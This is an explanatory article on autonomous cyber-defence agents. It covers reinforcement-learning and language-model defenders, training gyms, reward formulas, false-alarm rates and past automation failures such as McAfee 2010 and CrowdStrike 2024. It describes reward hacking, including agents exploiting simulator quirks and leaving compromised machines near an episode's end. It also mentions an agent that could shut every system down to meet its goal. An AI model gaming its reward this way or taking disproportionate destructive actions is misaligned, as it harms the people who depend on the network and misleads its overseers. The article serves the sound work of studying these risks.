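# Unpredictable behaviour in autonomous cyber-defence agents, and how far it can be anticipated before deployment

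## What an autonomous cyber-defence agent is and what it means to predict one

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is a program that detects an attack on a computer network, chooses a response and carries it out without waiting for a person. Researchers call the field autonomous cyber defence (ACD). The main argument for using such agents is speed. Some attacks cripple an organisation before an analyst has read the first alert, and most efforts to apply machine learning to security have automated only detection and left the response to people. Because nobody approves an agent's responses before they take effect, whoever switches it on needs to know beforehand what it is likely to do. This is hard to predict because the agent's behaviour comes from a training process or a language model, its developers have tested it mostly on imitations of the network it will defend, and attackers change their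 methods.

Definitions of autonomous cyber defence (ACD) vary. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), defines it as covering systems that harden machines, manage networks, detect threats, and respond to and recover from intrusions "without direct human tasking". The definition also requires the courses of action to be safe, proportionate and effective. Taken literally, that would exclude any agent that responds badly, so it is more useful here to define an ACD agent as software that detects attacks on a network and chooses and carries out responses without human tasking. Such an agent works inside its own organisation's network and does not strike back at the attacker's machines. People still design, test and audit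 it.

### One incident, step by step

Suppose an employee opens an attachment and a malicious program starts on her workstation. The program finds a saved password and uses it to log in to a file server.

The agent first observes the network through alerts from detection tools, entries from event logs and perhaps a list of running processes. These might show that a workstation has contacted eleven machines in a minute and that someone has logged in at an unusual hour, but neither event is labelled as an attack. The agent then decides on one of its available actions, such as inspecting the workstation more closely, and acts by sending a command through the organisation's management tools. The result becomes part of the next observation, and the loop starts again. On the second pass, the agent sees that the inspection found a malicious process and cuts the workstation off. On the third, it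 is defending a network that its own actions have altered, and it resets the employee's password and restores the server.

The agent usually has only a few kinds of action available. It can isolate a host (any computer on the network) by cutting its connections to the others. It can block traffic to or from an address, stop a single process, or restore a machine to a clean saved copy. It can reset credentials so that a stolen password no longer works, and patch the flaw that let the attacker in. It can also place a decoy, a fake service or server that legitimate users have no reason to touch, so that anyone who touches it is exposed as an intruder.

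Each of these covers many concrete commands. OpenC2, a standard vocabulary for instructing security tools, has twenty types of action in the list that CSET and CETaS reproduced, and a tool can carry out each in many ways. In their example, ten computers with ten programs each and ten security settings per program already give a thousand possible actions, about three times the 361 legal moves that a game of Go can offer.

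### Playbooks and the two main kinds of agent

Security teams can automate some of this with playbooks. A playbook is a fixed rule, written by a person, that links a type of alert to a response. For example, when the antivirus tool reports ransomware on a workstation, a playbook might isolate the workstation and page the analyst on duty. Anyone can read the response before an attack happens and correct it if it is wrong, but playbooks don't respond to alerts that no rule mentions.

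*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) puts software of this sort at one end of a scale of capability and systems that plan and learn at the other. *COHORT* (2026) divides agents more finely into scripted agents that follow a set sequence, planning agents that work out a sequence from a model of the network, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and agents built on large language models. The last two kinds dominate current research, and their responses are no longer written in a file that someone can read.

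Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The agent acts in an imitation of a computer network, a formula scores it after each step, and the training program adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high total scores become more likely. According to *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024), training usually takes thousands to millions of rounds, each played from a known starting state to the end. The result is a neural network, a large set of adjusted numbers. The agent that won one well-known competition used a handful of networks with 20,938 numbers in total, by CSET and CETaS's count, compared with 8.2 million for the Go program AlphaGo. Even at that smaller size, a person cannot find the agent's response to ransomware by reading the numbers.

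An agent built on a large language model uses a model already trained on a vast body of general text, and it needs no training on the particular network. Its developers describe the task in prose, feed it alerts as text and connect its output to security tools. It can give reasons for its choices in words, though those choices may change with the wording of what it reads. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that most defensive agents still rely on reinforcement learning, which does well at quick tactical choices such as changing a firewall rule but badly on unfamiliar network configurations.

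### Policy, reward and partial observation

RL has exact terms for what goes on in the loop, and most of them fit language-model agents too. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, describe network defence as a partially observable Markov decision process. Its main parts are these:

- the states, S: every possible condition of the network, including which hosts an attacker holds;
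- the actions, A: everything the agent can do;
- the transitions, P(s′ | s, a): the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s;
- the rewards, R: the numbers the agent receives after each step;
- the observations, Ω, with a rule O(o | s, a) for the probability that the agent receives observation o.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions and draws one at random according to them. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward function is the formula that produces the rewards.

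Researchers call the defender the blue agent, the simulated attacker the red agent and the simulated ordinary users green agents. Everything outside the blue agent belongs to the environment, including the staff and the attacker. The transition probabilities therefore depend on how the red agent behaves, and they differ from one attacker to another.

"Partially observable" means that the agent never has access to the network's full state. A single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte, as Hicks and colleagues point out, but the agent works from a short summary of the whole network. Different states can produce the same summary. For example, an administrator doing maintenance at night and an intruder using the administrator's password may leave identical log entries, and a policy based only on those entries has to treat the two alike.

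A reward function can lead an agent to follow rules that its designer never chose. As an example of a reward function, Hicks and colleagues give −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for making no intervention. Suppose one host has raised an alert, and the attacker is present with probability p. Assume that restoring always works, that the attacker does not come back, and that later rewards count in full. With one step left, restoring scores −1 and waiting scores 0.1 − 2p on average, so the best policy is to restore the host when p exceeds 0.55. With ten steps left, restoring at once scores −0.1 in total and waiting throughout scores 1 − 20p on average, so the threshold drops to 0.055, or about one in eighteen. Both thresholds follow from the three reward values and the number of steps left, but a designer who chose the rewards and the length of the exercise for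 other reasons may never have worked them out.

### Where the agents train

An agent learning by trial and error on a live network would make its errors there, so agents train in a cyber gym, a simulated or emulated network built for training. *Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence* (Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap, 2025) explains the difference. A simulated network represents machines and actions as objects in a program, while an emulated network connects virtual machines or containers into a working network. Simulation runs much faster but leaves out more detail.

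Researchers often use two simulated gyms. Yawning Titan, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, reduces a network to a graph of machines (nodes) and the connections between them. Each node has a vulnerability score, and the attacker either controls the node or does not. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) ran Yawning Titan with 2 to 50 nodes and gave the defender two actions, scan and restore, with a decoy as an optional third.

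CAGE 2 comes from the second Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation challenge, a public competition, and runs on CybORG, an Australian simulator. It models a company with 13 hosts in three subnets: five user machines, an enterprise section with three hosts and a separate host for the defender, and four operational machines. Firewalls divide the subnets, so the red agent must move from a user machine through the enterprise section to reach the operational server. The blue agent receives 52 bits, four per host. It can sleep, monitor, analyse, remove, restore or place a decoy, which makes 145 actions across all targets and decoy types. CSET and CETaS gave higher figures of 62 observations and 158 actions.

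### Three things one may fail to predict

People who call such an agent unpredictable may have quite different failures of prediction in mind.

Predicting an agent may mean predicting its choice, the action it takes in a given state. Once training has ended and the policy is fixed, this is in one way the easiest thing to find out, because anyone with the policy can feed in an observation and read the output. If the policy is stochastic, the output is a set of probabilities, which are still exact. But a 52-bit observation has about 4.5 quadrillion possible values, and although most will never occur, there are too many to list the agent's response to each, as a playbook would. Knowing how the agent was trained is not enough to predict its choices either, because training involves chance. Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents for each configuration to measure how much the results varied.

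They may instead mean its performance, which is how well it defends on average and at worst. Suppose two agents each face 100 simulated attacks on a 13-host network. The first loses one host in 95 of the attacks and all 13 in the other five, an average of 1.6. The second loses two hosts every time. The first agent has the better average, but the second has the better conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result over the worst fraction of cases. Over the worst 5% of attacks, the first agent loses 13 hosts and the second loses two. Bates and colleagues found that ACD research had until then reported only average reward and its variance. They also found that the scores can miss compromises. The gyms check the network at the end of each step, so if the attacker takes a machine and the defender clears it within the same step, the score shows no compromise.

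The last thing one might predict is the action's effect on the network. This depends on facts that may be in neither the policy nor the observation, such as which services need which servers, and when.

An agent can be predictable in one of these respects and unpredictable in another. Imagine a company with a workstation, a file server and a billing server that fetches its price list from the file server every night. The agent's policy is deterministic. It isolates any host that raises an alert and otherwise does nothing, so its choices are as easy to predict as a playbook's. How well it performs, however, depends on who attacks. It stops a clumsy attacker who sets off an alert on the workstation, but not a quiet one who sets off no alert until he has copied the files. Then one evening a false alarm goes off on the file server. The agent isolates it, and in the morning no invoices go out,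 although nobody had attacked the billing server and the agent had not touched it. Someone who knew the policy but not about the nightly fetch would not have predicted this.

An agent's success rate can also be predictable when its individual choices are not. Suppose an attacker picks one of two servers, and the agent tosses a coin to decide which one to put a decoy in front of. No one can predict the agent's choice, but as long as the attacker cannot see the coin, the agent catches him half the time whichever server he picks. If the agent always guards the first server, its choice is certain, but its success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on whether the attacker has found out. Some unpredictability of choice is therefore useful to a defender, and requiring an agent to be "predictable" without specifying what should be predictable may be a mistake.

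### From the 2017 workshop to the present

In October 2017, a NATO research group met in Prague to discuss intelligent autonomous agents. One of its questions was how to make sure that an agent would not take undesirable destructive actions. Misty Blowers, Hugh Harney and Gregory Wehner addressed that question in a chapter of the workshop's report (Kott and colleagues). They promised highly efficient agents but warned that these agents "will behave in ways we cannot predict".

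Their best example of an unpredictable effect is a set of network gateways, each of which has learned to reduce its performance when traffic from a single source suddenly rises. This is sensible for one gateway, but in an emergency traffic may surge everywhere, and if every gateway follows the same logic, they all slow down when people need the network most. Testing any one gateway would not have revealed the problem, so the chapter called for tests of whole groups in realistic surroundings. It also reported that some researchers wanted limits designed in from the start, while others wanted to leave the learning unconstrained until enough simulation had been done, so that agents could find solutions no human would have specified. Blowers, Harney and Wehner favoured restriction as the first design decision, but granted that an agent with too little autonomy may fail at its mission.

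Six years later Lohn and colleagues studied the field through two literature reviews and 23 interviews. They found no autonomous cyber-defence system in operational use and concluded that autonomous cyber defence could be achieved only "years into the future". They said a usable system must leave an audit trail, let operators redirect or stop it, and keep working on a network that does not exactly match the one it trained on. CSET and CETaS also gave the field one of its stock examples of a badly stated goal, in which an agent told only to keep malware off all systems could succeed by turning every system off. They asked for guidance on how trustworthy an agent must be before it may act without approval. In 2024 Oesch and colleagues reported that such agents were still not in use.

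Governments have since committed themselves more openly. According to *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025), British, American and Canadian defence research bodies formalised a joint programme on AI and cybersecurity in 2024, building on research whose stated goal is fully autonomous defence with less need for human intervention. Oesch and colleagues report that DARPA, the US defence research agency, asks developers in its CASTLE programme to show that their agents work on part of an actual network. Other groups have also moved beyond pure simulation. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested incident-response agents on a cyber range, a network set aside for exercises.

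Attackers have changed faster. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a campaign in which someone had used its model Claude to attack several networks at once with little human direction. Dotterrer and colleagues treat it as the first documented autonomous cyber attack and as a reason for defenders to automate too. They report that organisations are already experimenting with AI agents in high-stakes settings, so the 2023 finding that nobody had deployed an autonomous defender may be out of date. Still, they judge current agents unready for real operations, and they consider the obstacles more fundamental for defence than for offence. An attacking agent can be useful by doing one narrow task well, while a defending agent has to run continuously on a changing network, where a wrong action may disrupt the systems it protects.

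In November 2025 Hicks and colleagues brought together 25 specialists from universities, companies and government to discuss what makes a good training environment. According to the resulting paper, the main difficulty is turning the defence of a real network into a problem an agent can train on, rather than improving the learning algorithms. If the training environment is crude, an agent may learn to exploit quirks of the simulator, score very well there, and then behave "poorly, and unpredictably, in the real world".

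## How a defensive action can do harm, inside the network and beyond it

Nearly every action a defensive agent can take stops something from working. Isolating a host cuts off its legitimate users along with the intruder. Resetting a password locks out its owner, and restoring a machine from a saved copy erases whatever people have done on it since. An organisation accepts this disruption when an attack is under way and the response fits it. The response does more harm than good when there was no attack, when it causes more damage than the attack would have, or when another service needed the machine. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that a wrong action may even help an attacker by leaving a gap to exploit.

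### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detection tool examines one million events a day on a large network, such as logins and new connections, and ten of them are malicious. The tool flags 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it flags 9.9 of the ten malicious events and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. An agent that isolates a machine after every alarm therefore carries out about 1,000 wrongful isolations a day against ten rightful ones. The probability that an alarm points to a real attack is

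P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 10) / (0.99 × 10 + 0.001 × 999,990) ≈ 0.0098,

or about one in a hundred. Someone who hears that the tool errs on one harmless event in a thousand might expect nearly the opposite. But harmless events outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them swamps the real attacks. Better detection would barely help, because a tool that caught all ten attacks would add only a tenth of a rightful isolation per day. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to one in 100,000.

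A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the agent inspects each flagged machine before isolating it, and the inspection has the same error rates, the agent makes only about one wrongful isolation a day and still catches nearly all of the attacks. But an administrator working at night may set off the login alarm and also have remote-control tools running when the agent inspects his machine, so both checks fail together. If the inspection clears only half of the false alarms, 500 wrongful isolations a day remain.

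The agent may still be right to act on its alarms. If one alarm in a hundred is genuine, isolation does less harm on average than inaction when a missed intrusion is more than about a hundred times as damaging as a wrongful isolation. This leaves aside any harm caused by delay. The condition may well hold for a single laptop, but it is much less likely to hold for a hospital's records server. The calculation also changes if hundreds of the isolations affect one office on the same morning.

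### A correct alarm and a bad response

Suppose an agent correctly identifies adware on a clerk's workstation. Stopping the adware doesn't interrupt her work. Isolating the workstation stops her from working for a day, and isolating the whole subnet stops everyone in her department. The agent's detection is equally correct in all three cases. Some agents, like the scan-or-restore defenders that Bates and colleagues trained, have no mild response.

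Even a mild response can do damage if another service depends on the affected machine, as the billing server depended on the file server. A list of dependencies would help, but such lists go out of date, and some connections matter only once a month or only in an emergency. An agent trained only on ordinary weeks will not have been penalised for cutting the link that payroll uses on the last Friday of the month.

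How long the damage lasts depends partly on whether anyone can reverse the action. Operators can reconnect an isolated machine with one command, but only if the agent has left open the connection they need to send it. Restoring a machine to an earlier state destroys newer files and perhaps the traces that an investigator would need. Reversing an action also doesn't undo some of the harm outside the network, such as people leaving a pharmacy without their medicine while its server was disconnected.

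The best-documented accidents of this sort involved older automation rather than learning agents. In the McAfee failure of 2010 and the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, security software applied detection rules that people had written. The machines in DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge relied mainly on program analysis, the systematic examination and running of software to find its flaws. These cases are still relevant to learning agents because the damage came from letting software act on many machines before anyone had looked at the particular case.

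### A false alarm about a file that every machine needs

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a routine update, virus-definition file 5958. According to eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*, McAfee's researchers had written it to detect and remove a new threat that attacked essential Windows programs. On computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, the software mistook svchost.exe, a legitimate part of Windows, for a virus and tried to remove or quarantine it. Krebs on Security (2010) described machines that restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, listed denial of service, which many attackers set out to cause, among the symptoms.

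The lost connections made the mistake very hard to undo. Many companies used a central McAfee tool to update all their computers. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explained that this tool appeared to have spread the bad file faster but could not deliver the correction, because the affected machines had dropped off the network. Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* (2010) reported that staff had to go to each machine and either start it in safe mode or reinstall its software. A security expert told the magazine that one Swedish telephone company had lost 17,000 machines and Swedish municipalities another 10,000. McAfee said the update affected less than 1% of its corporate customers.

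The update passed McAfee's tests, but the company later told customers that those tests had left out the combination of Service Pack 3 and version 8.7 of its corporate antivirus product. One of its executives blamed a recent change to the test environment. Although nobody could have predicted the exact file and date, it was foreseeable that some signature would one day match a healthy system file, and that this would do far more harm than a false alarm about a media player.

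A rule forbidding the software to touch system files would have prevented the damage, but it would also have given attackers a safe place to hide malware. Krebs on Security noted that malware often injects itself into one such file, svchost.exe. A narrower rule could have required a person's approval before the software removed any file that Windows needs to start, though this would have slowed the response to real infections of those files.

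### One fault on millions of machines

If 1,000 machines each fail independently on one day in a thousand, about one fails each day. If all 1,000 run the same faulty rule and something triggers it everywhere once in a thousand days, the average is still one failure a day, but all the failures come on the same day. An organisation that can repair one machine a day may not be able to repair a thousand at once.

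CrowdStrike, a security company, makes monitoring software called Falcon, part of which runs in the core of Windows. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, the company sent out new detection rules meant to gather data on possible new methods of attack, and Windows machines that received them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then, the update had affected 8.5 million devices, a Microsoft figure reported by Doan and Day (2024) in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*. Withdrawing the file prevented further crashes but did not repair the machines that already had it, and about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were not online again until 29 July.

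CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition for this type of rule, which had 21 fields, and the software on each machine, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests and in the earlier rules, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never needed the missing value. One of the new rules required a particular value in that field. The software tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20, which led it to access memory outside the permitted range and crashed Windows. A separate program had checked the new rules before release, but that check was also based on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

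CrowdStrike had stress-tested the rule type in March and then released four sets of rules of that type without trouble. It gave this record as one reason for trusting the July update. But the record was no evidence about the 21st field, because no earlier rule had made the software read it. The 12 automated tests of the rule type all had a wildcard in that field, so more tests like them would also have passed.

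The general danger was foreseeable, though the particular mismatch was easy to miss. Software that runs in the core of Windows can crash the whole machine, and checking that a list entry exists before reading it is an ordinary precaution, which CrowdStrike added afterwards. The company also knew how to limit the harm from a bad release. It released new versions of the software itself in stages, starting with its own staff, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Its detection rules, which had to change quickly to keep up with new attacks, did not go through the same stages.

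If CrowdStrike had first sent the July rules to 1% of the machines that eventually received them, and waited, at most 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged release for these rules. Staged release works well against faults that appear at once, but a learning agent's error may stay hidden until the agent receives an unusual observation. If the first group of machines does not receive that observation during the waiting period, the faulty policy will be released to all the others. If every site runs a copy of the same deterministic policy, the same observation will produce the same wrong action at each one.

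### Weighing a repair against the downtime it causes

In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven machines attacked one another's software and defended their own without human help. DARPA organised the contest to speed up the development of systems that find and patch flaws before attackers can use them (DARPA, 2016). Each machine ran copies of the same flawed programs and had to decide whether a repair was worth the interruption it would cause.

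The scoring formula made this decision explicit. In Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, the designers of the scoring explain that a machine's score for each program in each round was

availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke or slowed the program. Security was 2 if no rival attacked the program successfully in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation rose with the machine's own successful attacks on its rivals. Replacing a program set its availability to zero for one round, so the program scored nothing that round. The designers chose this to imitate the cost of downtime in real organisations.

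The rules imply a threshold for patching. Suppose n rounds remain, rivals are expected to succeed against the unpatched program in a fraction q of them, and the evaluation term is held constant. Leaving the program alone scores an expected total of n(2 − q). A patch that stops every attack without slowing the program scores 0 in one round and 2 in each of the others, for a total of 2(n − 1). Patching is therefore better only if qn is greater than 2, meaning that rivals are expected to succeed in more than two of the remaining rounds. If the patch cuts availability to 0.6 and rivals would otherwise succeed in every round, patching is better only if more than six rounds remain, and at an availability of 0.5 it is never better.

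To do this sum, a machine had to estimate q and the availability after the patch, and the availability turned out to be very hard to estimate. Team Shellphish (2017), whose machine came third, reported in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that DARPA had not disclosed how it would calculate the performance penalty. The team's own measurements were so unreliable that it gave up testing the speed of its patches during the final. It relied instead on the scores that came back after submission, which meant the machine learned how a patch affected availability only after submitting it. DARPA's measurements of identical, unpatched programs also differed noticeably between teams.

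Teams in the contest could filter the network traffic reaching a program, but the time the filter took counted against them. According to Team Shellphish, the filtering rules for one program could also slow down other programs, and no team could have measured this before the game. All but two teams avoided filters because they were unsure how large the penalty would be. Price and colleagues had expected teams to use filters heavily, and interviews afterwards confirmed that some had avoided them for this reason.

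DARPA offered practice games, but these lasted only about five rounds, compared with about 95 in the final, and several machines showed signs of overload during the final. Computerworld reported that an entrant called Rubeus slowed down after issuing a patch, and that Mayhem, the winner, was out of action for most of the last 30 rounds. Mayhem could still win because an idle machine kept earning points, and a program that was left alone and not attacked scored as much as one with a perfect defence. A successful attack in the contest at worst halved one program's score for one round. Inaction could do more harm on a real network, where an intruder who takes one server can use it to reach the next.

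### Striking back at the wrong machine

In all of these cases the software acted on machines whose owners had agreed to run it. Automation could also act against the apparent source of an attack. In August 2014, James Bamford reported in *Wired* that Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, had described such a programme, called MonsterMind. Snowden said it would search internet traffic for the beginnings of foreign attacks, block them automatically and be able to retaliate without human involvement. The public description relies on Snowden's word and does not establish that the agency ever ran such a system.

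Snowden's main objection was that attackers route their traffic through computers in other countries. In his example, someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might strike a Russian hospital in response. More accurate tracing may not solve this. If the attacker has broken into the hospital's server and works from there, a system that correctly traces the attack to the server still strikes the hospital. An attacker who expected an automatic response could choose that server to get the hospital struck, which is one of several ways to provoke a harmful response on purpose.

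Between states, such a mistake could set off a chain of others. Suppose an agent in one country traces an attack to a server in another and floods it with traffic until it stops. The server belongs to a port authority, whose own agent detects an attack from abroad and responds in the same way. Both agents have followed their instructions, and both governments learn of the exchange only after it has begun. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, warn that automatic responses shorten crises in this way, changing the situation before diplomats can speak to each other.

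The danger is plausible, but the only evidence for it is hypothetical scenarios. Yazdinejad and colleagues themselves regard defence systems that choose their own responses as largely conceptual or at an early stage. Governments also have time between a cyber incident and any use of force to recognise an error, unless they have also automated the decisions that follow the incident.

### How far the owner's network contains the harm

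Developers of defensive agents can reply that their agents act only on the owner's network. This answers the objection to MonsterMind well, because an agent that cannot send an attack outside its network cannot attack a Russian hospital, however badly it misidentifies the source of an intrusion.

An organisation has the right to issue commands on its own network, but those commands can also harm people outside it, who may depend on the machines just as heavily. McAfee's software acted only on its customers' own computers, yet eWeek reported that several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without serious injuries that day, and that police and fire departments in Kentucky also had trouble. The patients had no contract with McAfee and probably didn't know which antivirus product the hospital used.

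Shared services weaken the reply further. Suppose an online shop's agent blocks the internet address an attack came from. Internet providers often place many customers behind a single address, so the block may shut out hundreds of shoppers along with the attacker, even though the agent changed only the shop's own firewall. If the agent resets a password that a supplier's software uses to fetch orders, deliveries stop as well.

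In a cloud data centre, the harm a defensive action can do depends largely on whose agent takes it. A customer's agent can normally isolate only that customer's virtual machines, which are separate computers in software that share physical hardware. The provider's agent can isolate a single virtual machine or the whole physical server it runs on. Suppose 40 customers have virtual machines on one server, and one of those machines is attacking the others. Either action stays within the provider's own network, but isolating the server also cuts off 39 customers who have done nothing wrong. The provider may have no record of what their machines are for, since customers have good reasons not to tell it.

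Control can also come from outside the organisation. CrowdStrike's customers owned the computers that crashed, but the company decided when the new rules arrived, and customers could not delay them by choosing an older software version. An organisation that lets a supplier remotely update its defensive agent's policy would be in much the same position.

A defensive action on one electricity network can affect operators of others, including those in other countries. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe an agent that detects apparently malicious commands aimed at a substation's protective equipment. Within milliseconds, it isolates part of the control network and reroutes traffic. This is sensible for that substation, but a neighbouring operator may rely on the same connections and receive no warning. According to the paper, operators today would usually limit such a system to network changes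 and require human approval before it alters protective settings or physical switches. This restriction makes direct physical damage less likely, but an operator who loses data from a neighbouring grid may still have to act on incomplete information.

The reply therefore works best for a self-contained office network, where the agent's mistakes mainly harm the organisation that chose to use it. It is not enough for hospitals, cloud providers and power companies, where a useful assessment would have to identify who relies on each machine the agent can affect.

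### Who answers for an action nobody chose

When an agent cuts off a service by mistake, there may be no person who made that decision. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a "governance latency gap", in which a safe response may have to happen faster than any person or procedure can authorise it. They conclude that the real decisions are instead made earlier, at the design stage, when people choose what the agent may do. Designers, vendors, operators and owners then share responsibility, but many rules are still written as if a particular person made the decision at the time.

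If a military command runs an agent that disables a foreign server, its government would have difficulty escaping responsibility under existing international law by showing that no officer gave the order. The articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001 treat the conduct of a state organ as the state's own, even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The articles do not generally require intent, though particular obligations may.

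A state also cannot easily excuse itself by saying that it misidentified the attacker. The same articles allow a state to respond to a wrongful act with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful, but only against the state responsible. The Commission's commentary adds that a state that takes countermeasures after wrongly judging an act to be unlawful does so at its own risk. An agent that struck back automatically would expose its government to this risk each time it acted.

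International bodies took up these questions years ago. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) connected cyber operations with the debate over autonomous weapons in a 2017 paper, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. In 2019 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence published *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, by Rain Liivoja, Maarja Naagel and Ann Väljataga. Dotterrer and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that no organisation has specifically addressed the new challenges, but their claim that there are still no working rules is better supported. Yazdinejad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after comparing the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, the OECD's AI recommendation and the UN's norms for states in cyberspace. These set out values such as accountability and transparency, but give operators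 no concrete limits for defensive actions that take milliseconds.

The laws of armed conflict also require a commander to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Dotterrer and colleagues ask how anyone can ensure compliance if no human makes that judgement when the agent acts. But they also cite research suggesting that agents can sometimes act in the spirit of these laws without human approval, and might avoid mistakes that people make under stress. A commander could set limits beforehand, but only for effects that someone can estimate. If nobody knows that a military network and a civilian clinic share a server, neither the commander nor the agent can take the clinic into account.

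The law on states is less help with private companies, which run most of these networks. A company's actions do not normally count as its government's unless the government directs or controls them. If a power company's agent disrupts a grid across the border, that grid's operator may have to rely on contracts or ordinary liability law, possibly in a foreign court. It would need to show who was at fault, which could be the vendor for training the agent badly, the owner for giving it too much authority, or the staff who connected it for leaving out a dependency.

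Tracing an action to its operator may become harder as agents multiply. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents on which about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million accounts. They are mainly concerned with agents that attack. A company's defensive agents should be easier to trace, because the company can log every command, but the log may not show why the agent chose a command or who should have prevented it. Eighteen days after its update crashed 8.5 million machines, CrowdStrike could name the mismatched field, the missing check and the test that should have found them. If an agent's policy is stored as thousands of numbers adjusted during training, investigators may have no comparable line of code to point to.

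## Reward functions and the behaviour they produce

An agent trained by reinforcement learning develops its policy during training, using a reward function that someone has written. Reward functions are short, and the one for CAGE 2 fits on a single line. Anyone trying to anticipate an agent's behaviour can read its reward function before the agent has acted, and see which trade-offs would earn it a higher score. The reward function doesn't show whether training will find those trade-offs, and experiments have produced some surprising results.

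### The CAGE 2 reward, term by term

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, write the reward that the blue agent receives at each step as

r = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − B − 10 × I.

H and S are the numbers of ordinary hosts and servers that the red agent holds. B is 1 if the blue agent restored a machine in that step and 0 otherwise. I is 1 if the red agent carried out an "impact", the last stage of its attack, which disrupts a service the company needs to operate. The formula subtracts one from H because the red agent has a permanent foothold on a machine called User0, which, according to *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024), does not work as a proper user host. The blue agent can only lose points, so its best possible score is 0.

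Suppose the red agent compromises one user machine with n steps left, and the intrusion does not spread. The defending agent loses 0.1n points if it leaves the machine alone, or 1 point if it restores the machine and the machine then stays clean. Restoring therefore gives a better score only when more than ten steps remain, and with fewer than ten the agent scores better by leaving the machine compromised. The agent loses a full point per step for a compromised server, so restoring a server gives a better score whenever more than one step remains.

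Intrusions in CAGE 2 do spread, and the large penalty for an impact can make restoring a machine worthwhile even near the end of an episode. With five steps left, leaving the machine compromised loses 0.5 points plus an expected 10p, where p is the probability that this leads to one impact before the end. Restoring it loses 1 point, so restoring is better once p exceeds 0.05, ignoring the smaller penalties on the way. A real network has no final step, and even in CAGE 2 an agent can exploit the end of the episode exactly only if it knows the current step. The 52-bit observation doesn't include the step number, so an agent without memory must follow the same rule at step 5 and step 95, although one with memory could count the steps.

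Bates and colleagues point out that the formula also gives equal penalties to losses that are not equally serious. The penalty for losing an enterprise host is the same as for losing the operational server, although an attacker on the operational server is much closer to an impact. The penalty for losing an ordinary machine in the operational subnet is as small as for losing a user's machine, although the operational machine is closer to the target. An agent trained on this formula has little immediate reason to clear an ordinary operational machine, and an attacker who came through it could benefit.

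The formula penalises the restore action but not the remove action, which stops a malicious process, so an agent loses no points by using remove where it isn't needed. On a real machine, a needless remove could stop a process that somebody relies on, and the agent would not have learned from this reward to avoid that.

The reward in the program can also differ from the formula on paper, and reading the formula will not reveal the difference. Emerson and colleagues found that in the original CAGE 2 software only certain types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a lost host. An agent could lose a host to another type of exploit without being penalised, and sometimes its observation did not show the loss either. The corrected software was released with MiniCAGE, a lighter version of the same scenario that runs up to 1,000 times faster.

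Changing the reward values changes how an agent behaves. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes experiments in another simulator, Cyberwheel, in which a language model proposed new values to make the defender more proactive. The new values altered how often the trained agents placed decoys and how often they did nothing.

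### Reward hacking

An agent is reward hacking when it collects a high reward without achieving what the designers meant the reward to represent. In cyber defence, according to Hicks and colleagues, this means maximising the score without a valid defensive policy. Abandoning the user machine nine steps before the end is a small example. Developers can recognise an agent that fails to learn by its poor score, but a reward-hacking agent scores well, and more training on the same reward may only make it better at exploiting that reward.

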